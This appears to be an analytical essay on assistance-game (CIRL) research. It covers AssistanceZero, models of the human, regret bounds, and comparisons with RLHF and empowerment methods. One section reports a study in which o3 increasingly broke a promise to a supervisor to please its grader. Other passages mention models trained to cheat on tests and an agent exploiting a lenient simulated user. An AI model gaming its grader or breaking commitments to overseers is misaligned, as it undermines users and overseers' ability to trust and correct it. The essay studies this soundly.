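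An assistant that has probability p of being right about a block gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by placing it, so placing it is worthwhile only if p is above ½. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so it first learns to leave the blocks alone, and then it gets no practice in choosing them. The reward is also noisy, because it also depends on what the human does and because a sensible guess will sometimes be wrong.

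The best of many PPO variants built 7% of the house. It relied on an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block, and on counting only the assistant's own blocks towards its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that the second change could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could do the work itself. The second change also means that the variant no longer solves an assistance game.

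### Separating prediction from action

Their solution, AssistanceZero, is an extension of AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses a move by tree search. It simulates many continuations of the game and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. To do this it has to know what position each move leads to and what the outcome is worth. An assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on the human and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with a memory of the game so far and four outputs, or heads:

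- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The reward-parameter head gives the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

Each simulation starts from the real history of the game, h, and goes as follows:

1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations and those that the policy head likes but the search has seldom tried.
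2. It draws an action for the human from the human-action head and adds both actions to the history, which gives h′.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses: R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) · p̂(θ | h′).
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not seen before, asks the value head what that history is worth, and uses the answer to update the estimates for all the actions that led there.

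Laidlaw and colleagues ran 100 search simulations per move in training and 20 in testing. The network then learns to match the search's choices, the reward that followed, the human's moves and the actual house, which it can learn directly because the simulator supplies it. The reward-parameter head, which predicts the house, tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so they added a penalty for changing its predictions too fast. In a smaller test, removing the penalty cut the assistant's share of the house from 25% to 18%, and removing the network's memory cut it to zero.

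With the same simulated human as before, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The human took 158 actions, down from 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the search helps by training the network rather than by adding computation during play.

This result supports Shah and colleagues' argument, but slightly awkwardly, because they favoured merging learning and control into a single policy. PPO does that, and it failed. AssistanceZero works because it separates predicting the goal from choosing the action, which makes it look more like a reward learner. Unlike a reward learner, it updates its predictions after each imagined human action, so the search can allow for what the assistant will find out later. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not report results for a version whose predictions stay fixed during the search, so we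 can't tell how much of the 27% came from planning around future information, which is the advantage the theory predicts, and how much came from predicting houses well.

### Eight simulated humans

An assistant trained against a simulated human is useful only if real people behave similarly. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build houses as well as they could. Three imitated five people who had been recorded building houses. One of these learned from nine solo sessions, one from nine sessions with an expert helper, and one from both sets. The last three each combined one of the imitators with a tree search for rewarding actions, a method known as piKL. The table shows both reinforcement learning models, one imitator and one piKL model. Prediction error falls as a model assigns higher probability to people's actual moves, so lower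 is better.

| Simulated human | Prediction error, people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-seeking models built much faster than people do, predicted people's moves very badly, and produced the worst assistants. The PPO model approximates the noisy choice rule that Fisac and colleagues used to model the human, so these results count against an assumption in much of the programme's earlier work. The pure imitation model predicted people's moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly.

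Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation with search as their human model. They adjusted one setting until the model both predicted people fairly well and built at about their speed, so by Worrall's construction test, matching that speed doesn't count in the model's favour. The models that predicted people best did not produce the best assistants, much as Milli and Dragan had warned in 2019. Their warning was about a robot's ability to infer goals, and the 2025 comparison used simulated humans, but a problem anticipated within the programme still appeared in a much larger game.

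### Better than what?

With the chosen human model, the simulated human needed 245 actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with two assistants trained much as companies train commercial ones. The first learned to predict the moves of simulated builders without seeing their blueprints, roughly as a code-completion tool learns from other people's programs. The second started from the first and learned to imitate the expert helper, which corresponds to the supervised fine-tuning of a chatbot. The human needed 240 actions with the first assistant, which built 2% of the house, and 241 with the second, which built 3%.

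The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the assistance game. The fine-tuned assistant learned from nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero practiced for about eight million steps in a simulator that provided the correct house afterwards. We might expect an assistant with so much more feedback to win under any theory of assistance.

The paper also lacks a full RLHF baseline, although it presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explained that RLHF normally involves a single agent, and that raters usually compare single responses. More than half of the assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements, and a rater would struggle to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They added that for language models, fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF. These are fair practical reasons, but raters could have compared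 longer stretches of play, as Shani and colleagues had done with whole conversations. The fine-tuned assistant was also so unhelpful in Minecraft that further training had plenty of room to improve it. The experiment therefore shows that AssistanceZero beats imitation from a small set of examples, but not that it beats RLHF.

The human study had 16 participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Since people get faster at a house they have built before, Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order across participants. They also told participants nothing about which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the averages were:

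| Assistant | Rating (with 90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study is small but well designed, and the difference in ratings between the two machines is too large to attribute to chance. It is an easy test of the theory, though, because "people will do better with our assistant" is the kind of prediction Meehl complained about. Nor was this a new kind of result, since Fern and colleagues had reported savings for 12 students in 2014.

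### Learning from corrections

The assistant's most striking behaviour is its response to correction. In one example, it builds the walls of a house too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant breaks the rest. Nobody programmed this, and several founding texts had said that a machine uncertain about its goal would accept correction.

The behaviour follows from Bayes' rule and a sensible human model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is 80% sure the wall should be five blocks high and thinks it might otherwise be four. A person who wants five rows will break a block in the top row only by accident, say 1% of the time, while one who wants four will do it 20% of the time. After seeing one block broken, the assistant's probability for four rows is

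(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

Removing each of the other blocks in that row is then worth 2 × 0.83 − 1 ≈ 0.67 points on average, so the assistant removes them all. The reward already gives points for removing wrong blocks, but nobody built in the step from one block to the whole row.

So the behaviour was predicted in general terms, and it does occur with real people. But the evidence consists of participants' comments and illustrated examples. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report how often a correction led the assistant to fix similar mistakes, or how often it drew the wrong conclusion. The prediction is also not specific to CIRL, because the calculation treats the person's habits as fixed, as Fern and colleagues did.

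The same arithmetic yields a riskier prediction, that the assistant will restore blocks people have deliberately removed, mostly when it is confident and mistaken. If it starts out 99% sure that the wall should have five rows, seeing a person break one block raises the probability of four rows only to about 17%, and its best move is to put the block back. This is a small version of the problem of fully updated deference. Researchers could test the prediction in recorded games, because the network's own predictions show how confident it was before each correction. Users would not welcome this behavior, but finding it would support the theory by confirming with people a result that researchers had derived years earlier.

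### Which theory did they solve?

Laidlaw and colleagues describe an assistance game as a game between two players, but before solving it they fix the human's policy and compute a best response. Fern and colleagues used the same formulation, which drops the claim that the human is a player. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both that work and CIRL with introducing assistance games.

The 2025 paper cites the 2016 paper to justify a simple human policy that depends only on the state and θ. But the optimal human in the 2016 paper also considers the robot's current belief. She needs to do this to teach well, because what is worth signalling depends on what the robot already believes. The simulated human in the 2025 paper has even less reason to teach, because she plans ahead as if the assistant will do nothing. This is close to the assumption that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced CIRL to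 avoid.

The imitation models may have learned some teaching behaviour from the data. They take the history of the game as input, and half of the recorded sessions included a human helper, so if people signalled to the helper, the models could have learned to do the same. But the models would not change how they signal if a designer replaced AssistanceZero with a different assistant, even though real people might.

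The best defence of this choice is that the alternative works badly. Equilibria are hard to compute, and a game can have several, including some that rely on reversed codes. When Woodward and colleagues let the assistant and its partner adapt to each other freely, the assistant misread real people in 12% of games. A model based on recordings ties the assistant to conventions people already have. It is also the cautious option under Milli and Dragan's ranking.

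A defender can add that a best response is half of an equilibrium. Researchers could record people who are used to AssistanceZero, fit a new human model to the recordings, train a new assistant against that model, and repeat. If this process converged, each side would respond well to the other, and the human would again be a player in the game. Nobody has yet published the second round. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* might offer another way to restore that role, by adding a single step of reasoning about teaching to an ordinary human model.

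Some evidence also suggests that adaptation doesn't matter much in this game. The imitation model trained on people building alone had a prediction error of 2.11 for sessions without a helper and 2.15 for sessions with one. The model trained on people with a helper had errors of 2.13 and 2.06. Each predicts its own kind of session slightly better, as expected if people behave a little differently when they have help. But the model trained on both kinds had errors of 1.89 and 1.99, so having twice as much data helped more than having the right kind. If people had changed their behaviour drastically for the helper, mixing the sessions should have made the predictions worse. These figures come from only five people, and teaching could consist of a few informative moves that disappear in an average over thousands. Still, they suggest that an assistant for building houses can ignore the fourth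 hard-core claim without losing much performance. Ignoring it is therefore a reasonable engineering choice, but the assistant's success is almost no evidence about whether the claim is true.

### When both players learn

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, again including Russell, restores the second player. The game lasts T rounds. In each round the human sees a new θ and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The players start without a common code and have to develop one while playing.

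Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by what they call assistance regret:

α · max Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σₜ r(what the players actually did; θₜ).

The maximum is over all pairs of fixed policies, so the first term is a share α of what the best code would have earned if both players had used it from the beginning. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Finding the best code by brute force is impractical even in small games. With ten possible preferences and four actions for each player, there are 4^14, or about 268 million, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for which regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the players can agree beforehand on how to announce a change of code, regret grows only as the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors.

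They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. To see why, suppose a woman can make two gestures and her robot has to match each one to a dish. She has six possible moods. Curry suits moods 1, 2 and 3, soup suits 4, 5 and 6, and noodles suit 1, 2, 4 and 5. Curry and soup together cover all six moods. If the robot starts with noodles because they suit the most moods, either of the other dishes adds only one more, and one mood is left out. With many gestures and dishes, finding the best combination is a well-known hard problem called maximum coverage, and any instance of it can be rewritten as an assistance game in which the human's actions serve only as signals.

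The result is a theoretical advance because it shows that better algorithms can't remove all the difficulty of assistance games. Even two players who want exactly the same thing may be unable to find the best way of communicating in a reasonable time. The 63% guarantee is the best possible in the worst case, though ordinary cases may be much easier.

The proof also indicates that the players can keep total regret small if the human rarely changes her code and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. Researchers could test this on people, for instance by checking whether those who keep their signals steady get better help from the same assistant. The human's side of the algorithm is less realistic, because she has to solve a large optimisation problem to choose her code. A theorem about what happens if she follows the algorithm doesn't establish what people will do.

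None of this applies directly to AssistanceZero. In Minecraft, one goal lasts for up to 1,500 steps, while each goal in the 2026 game lasts for one step. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list longer tasks with a single goal as an open problem. The assistant in their game also sees the reward after every round, which the 2016 definition doesn't allow. That rule matters less in their game, because θ may change in the next round and the assistant is learning a code rather than a preference.

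The guarantee also requires that preferences not change in response to what the players do, though they can otherwise vary in any way from round to round. If an adversary could choose each new preference after studying the players' past behaviour, in some games with three preferences and two signals any pair of learners would lose at least a sixth of a point per round for ever. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone like Bob, who converts to conspiracy theories in an example from Carroll and colleagues.

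### An advance for the older model

The 2025 solver was mainly an engineering advance, and a big one. People had largely dismissed assistance games as intractable outside toy problems, and Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a good approximate solution can be found for a game with vastly more goals than any before it. Success was not guaranteed, since a standard algorithm failed at the same task. But the result is about algorithms, and it removed an obstacle that the programme had created by choosing such a demanding model. By Laudan's standard, the credit depends on what the solved game does for people, and so far it has given 16 people moderately useful help with building houses.

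The solver's tree search came from elsewhere, but its two added heads correspond to the two things an assistance game hides from the assistant, which are the goal and the human's next move. Scaling up was also part of the programme's plan from the start. It would therefore be too harsh to call the solver ad hoc in Lakatos's third sense, as a borrowed technique with no connection to that plan. However, the work makes no novel prediction that depends on the theory of 2016. Its results support the three hard-core claims that CIRL shares with Fern and colleagues, and they would be the same if the fourth hard-core claim were false.

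The method also has not spread to the assistants that most people use. *AssistanceZero* ends with a proposal for applying assistance games to language models, but *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) noted that nobody had yet done this with modern language-model agents. A year later, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues wrote that Malik's and Laidlaw's solvers cannot handle goals stated in ordinary language. They built their own assistant differently, but they too began by fixing the user's policy. Research that keeps the human as a player has continued, but its only evidence from people working with such an assistant is still a 2018 pilot study with 12 participants.

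## How does the programme compare with its rivals?

Lakatos held that one research programme supersedes another when it explains what the other got right and also predicts novel facts that the other didn't, some of which turn out to be true. Wave mechanics superseded Bohr's programme in this way. Popularity doesn't count, so a method can become standard across an industry without superseding a rival programme.

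The two main rivals to assistance games are RLHF, with its successors, and empowerment methods, which try to help people without working out what they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes both as special cases of assistance games. On its account, the human in RLHF acts only to give information about the reward, and an empowerment measure stands in for a reward that the assistant doesn't know. This redescription gives assistance games no credit for the rivals' results unless it also predicts something about them.

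### The spread of RLHF

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's preferences and a second network to maximise that model's reward. Researchers later adapted the method to language models, including InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Some successors, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model. Others replace human raters with automated graders, such as programs that test a model's code. By 2025 even *AssistanceZero* described pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as the dominant way to train assistants.

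Lawrence Chan led the bandit study in which people are still learning what they like, starting it as a Berkeley intern in 2017. In 2026 he wrote that assistance formalisms never gained much traction. By 2022 the default was to train a reward model and optimise against it, without a human acting alongside the machine or any explicit uncertainty about what that person wants. He thought the formalisms were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. As far as he could tell, almost nobody in AI safety had built on his paper.

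This is one person's judgement, but he knew the work as an insider. His claim about difficulty was truer before 2025 than it is now. His charge that the theory was unfruitful is close to what Lakatos meant by degeneration, but it seems too harsh on the off-switch work, where Garber and colleagues derived consequences that few readers of the 2016 paper would have expected.

RLHF has outcompeted the programme, producing far more useful assistants. But it includes no account of when an assistant should ask, wait or accept being switched off, so it can't explain the conditions for deference that assistance-game researchers proved. By Lakatos's rule, it therefore hasn't superseded the programme.

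### Designers don't choose how a trained model reasons

Rohin Shah, who made the case for assistance over reward learning in 2020, has given a different reason for not working on assistance games. He still thinks well of the framework and would be keen to develop it if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, but he doubts that it works if advanced AI comes from scaling up deep learning.

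In deep learning, training in effect searches for a program that scores well, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. To get the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from watching them. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason like the assistant in the theory. Nobody knows how to ensure that training finds one of these, and Shah noted that anyone who tries ends up working on the same problems as other alignment researchers.

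AssistanceZero partly answers him, because it separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. But the assistant helped just as much with its search turned off, so the network had learned to pick good actions directly, and nobody has established how it does this.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a better answer because their assistant needs no training of its own, and a designer can read its guesses about the user's intent and set the penalty for asking a question. But ordinary language models supply the guesses, the weights and the reward estimates, so Shah's objection applies to all three.

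### Models that please their grader

Recent evidence bears on Shah's objection. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that seeks its grader's approval behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, when completing the task meant breaking that promise.

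They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend for harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

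Training a model in an assistance game instead would not necessarily avoid this problem. Suppose an automated judge knows the user's hidden task and scores each conversation by how well the assistant completed it. One model tries to infer what the user wants, and another tries to infer what the judge will reward. Because the judge rewards completing the user's task, the second model is just as uncertain as the first. It asks the same questions, accepts the same corrections and gets the same score, so training does not favour either model. The behaviour that assistance-game researchers look for is therefore no evidence of which model they have.

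Training in an assistance game might still help somewhat. A judge with access to the real task should be harder to fool than a rater who sees only the output, so pleasing the judge should less often earn more reward than helping the user. Exploitable graders do seem to strengthen the tendency to please the judge. In models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the grader's supposed preference shifted one feature of coding style by an average of 86 points instead of 33 for one open model, and 15 instead of 2 for another. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a well-meaning model, so better coverage in training may not remove the tendency. They did not test a model trained in an assistance game.

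This result affects the programme's first hard-core claim, that the machine's only objective is the human's payoff. The claim is true by definition in the mathematics, but for a trained network it is a hypothesis about what the network learned, and nobody has yet shown that assistance games make it more likely to be true. The result doesn't favour RLHF, which does no better, but it does weaken Russell's argument that assistance games could lead to provably beneficial machines, at least if those machines are neural networks.

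### Helping without guessing the goal

The other rival avoids inference about goals altogether. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions can affect what happens. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state she ends up in, I is the information that one carries about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In a predictable world, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that she can reach.

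In their illustration, a robot controls four doors and can decide which to open for a person without asking where they are going. To use invented numbers, suppose a woman is in a hallway with all the doors closed. She can only stay where she is, so her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the robot opens door B, she can be in either of two places, which is 1 bit. Opening C as well gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Opening A or D too would add nothing, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

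Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference in a simulated grid. Four heavy blocks surrounded a person, and a robot that could move them didn't know which square she wanted to reach:

| Robot's method | She reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
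| Goal inference, right goal not among the candidates | 55% | 3.30 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the square the human wanted. She then waited beside the block, the robot learned nothing more, and they remained stuck. This was partly due to the method that Du and colleagues chose for comparison, which does not solve an assistance game. A robot that had solved the game would tend to avoid covering a square she might want, and would treat her waiting as evidence of what she wanted. But assistance games do have a weakness when the right goal isn't among the candidates, because evidence cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

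They also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot. Landings succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also earned a bonus for a rough measure of empowerment. The ordinary copilot earned reward for landing at the person's site but had to infer its location from her last 20 inputs. This setup is already close to an assistance game, so the study is better evidence for adding empowerment to such a game than for replacing the game with empowerment. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the landing.

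In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) made the idea practical for larger problems by measuring the influence of the actions people actually take, instead of the most influence they could have. In one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, their assistant scored 91.3 with a simulated human, compared with 39.2 for an assistant that inferred a reward function. However, the inference method was a weak baseline, because an assistant acting at random scored 69.3 in that kitchen, and in the other two kitchens the inference method did about as well as random play.

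Ellis and colleagues then applied empowerment to language models that help people write code. Boilerplate is predictable, so writing it gives a programmer little influence over the result. They trained an assistant to complete code while the completion's probability under a language model stays above a threshold, and then stop so that the person can decide. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so the assistant suggests the first three tokens.

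In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to the same model without the training, which was limited to 20 tokens at a time. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's. The assistant also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

None of these studies included an assistant trained by solving an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* contains the closest thing to a direct comparison, though the paper does not present it as one. Its Minecraft baseline that predicts the builder's next move acts only when it is confident, much like the assistant of Ellis and colleagues, and it helped far less than AssistanceZero. However, Minecraft players and programmers need different kinds of help, and the baseline did not learn where to stop.

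Assistance-game theory can explain much of empowerment's success. Myers and colleagues proved that empowerment over a long horizon sets a lower bound on a person's average reward if, among other conditions, her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. An assistant that knows so little about her should keep many goals within reach, as Turner and colleagues had derived from an assistance game two years earlier. The theory also implies that empowerment will do badly when the assistant knows that someone wants something that would reduce her options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only maximised the family's options would hinder that decision.

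So empowerment has not superseded assistance games either. It has more evidence from studies with people than CIRL does, and it still works when the list of possible goals is wrong. But assistance-game theory better explains when to use empowerment. The two camps also overlap, since Anca Dragan co-wrote the 2016 paper and all three empowerment papers.

### Assistance games for language models

The programme could compete directly with RLHF on language models, and *AssistanceZero* outlines how. The players' actions are chat messages, and the state is the conversation so far. The reward parameters θ are a written description of a task, which only the human sees. A language model plays the human, possibly after fine-tuning on real conversations, and another language model judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished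 program has to pass.

Laidlaw and colleagues expected such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, because it would be planning over a whole conversation without knowing the task. They also expected it to deceive less, because the judge would still give it a low score if it fooled the simulated user into thinking the task was done. Hidden tests would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

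A group at Berkeley has since run a very similar experiment. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) took users' aims from real conversations and trained a small language model to help simulated users. The aims were hidden from the model but shown to the judges. The group cites *AssistanceZero* but presents its work as a study of user simulators, not as a test of assistance games.

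Their main result is that whether people preferred the trained assistant depended on how the user was simulated in training. When a language model simply role-played the user, training raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 people, participants preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on what real people had typed, participants preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. A larger fine-tuned model also improved results, at least on a benchmark of real requests, but a larger role-playing model did not.

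This is a success of sorts for the programme. Assistance-game researchers had long argued that a poor human model would produce a poor assistant, and in Minecraft the simulated humans that least resembled real people had produced poor assistants. Here the same thing happened with language models and a few hundred real people. The result also settles a detail of the 2025 proposal, which made fine-tuning the simulated human on real conversations optional. Without that fine-tuning, training an assistant with the simulated human seems to bring real users no benefit. But roboticists have a similar lesson about simulators of all kinds, so the lesson isn't unique to the programme.

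*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports another failure. The simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal whenever the agent asked whether it had anything else to share, so the agent soon learned to ask little else. This strategy is a best response to that simulated user but useless with a real one. The remedy was to train the agent with a stricter simulated user.

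*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants did better on a benchmark of user requests, and took much less computation to train, when the reward came from the simulated user instead of a separate judge. The separate judge is the proposal's main safeguard, which Laidlaw and colleagues wanted because users can be fooled. If developers drop the judge to save money, they may bring back the incentive to deceive, and a benchmark of helpfulness might not reveal it.

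### Borrowed or rediscovered?

Researchers outside the programme had already obtained clarifying questions by a similar route. In February 2025, two months before *AssistanceZero* appeared, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, blamed RLHF's habit of rewarding one reply at a time for assistants that guess instead of asking. They scored each reply m by the conversation it was likely to lead to:

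value of m = E[R(conversation so far, m, what follows | g)],

where g is the user's goal. The reward R combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to deal with, and a rating of how engaging the conversation was. A language model that knows g plays the user, and the assistant has to infer g.

Their assistant asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions in a test unlike its training, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked more needless questions, answering 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. In a study with 201 people writing documents, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. People took longer with a version that was only instructed to be proactive, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same things.

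Mathematically, this is nearly an assistance game, with a hidden goal, a shared reward and a fixed model of the human. But Wu and colleagues do not cite the assistance-game literature. They started from a practical complaint about RLHF and arrived at much the same objective, which suggests that the objective is sensible. The programme can't take credit for leading them to it, however, and the best evidence from real people that this kind of planning produces useful questions comes from outside the programme.

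The programme's influence is clearer in other work. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derived their assistant from the 2016 definition, and Suh and colleagues knew of the 2025 solver. So some researchers borrowed the programme's ideas and others rediscovered them. Nearly all of this work leaves out the claim that the human is a player, because the simulated user's way of responding stays fixed while the assistant learns. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes. They propose this to keep the simulator realistic, but it would also partly restore the claim that the human is a player.

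### What defenders can reply

One reply is that the programme started too early. Chan recalled that in 2017 the standard solvers worked poorly on his problem, in which the robot had to track what the human believed about her own tastes. He spent much of a summer getting a neural network to learn policies for a simple bandit problem. No language model could yet simulate the user or judge the outcome, and GPT-2 came out a month after his paper. Lakatos's view that young programmes should be judged leniently would apply.

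But the work that became RLHF also dates from 2017, and its developers had the same hardware but needed less from it. Their method required only comparisons between outputs, so it could use each increase in computing power as it came, whereas assistance games first needed a solver and a model of the human. Limited hardware has also become a weaker excuse with time, because capable language models have been widely available since about 2022.

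Defenders can also point to robotics, where the ideas have spread further than Chan's verdict suggests. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) say that assistance games are widely studied as a model of robots that learn what people want, and that scalable solvers have recently appeared. They built a drone-racing coach that takes over some of the controls and steps back when a mistake would be instructive. In a study of 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by an average of 27.9%, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two competing coaches.

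Yet Wang and colleagues concluded that an assistance game was the wrong model for coaching. The learner wants to fly well now and is willing to rely on the coach, while the coach wants her to fly well alone later. Since the two have different rewards, they defined a non-cooperative game. They kept the hidden parameter, which is now the learner's skill, and the reduction to a single-agent problem, but dropped the shared payoff.

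A defender might answer that the learner wants to become a better pilot, so the coach shares her goal and the game is cooperative after all. That may be true, but if researchers can always save the hard core by redescribing what somebody wants, the redescription is ad hoc in Lakatos's sense unless it predicts something about coaching that Wang and colleagues' model doesn't.
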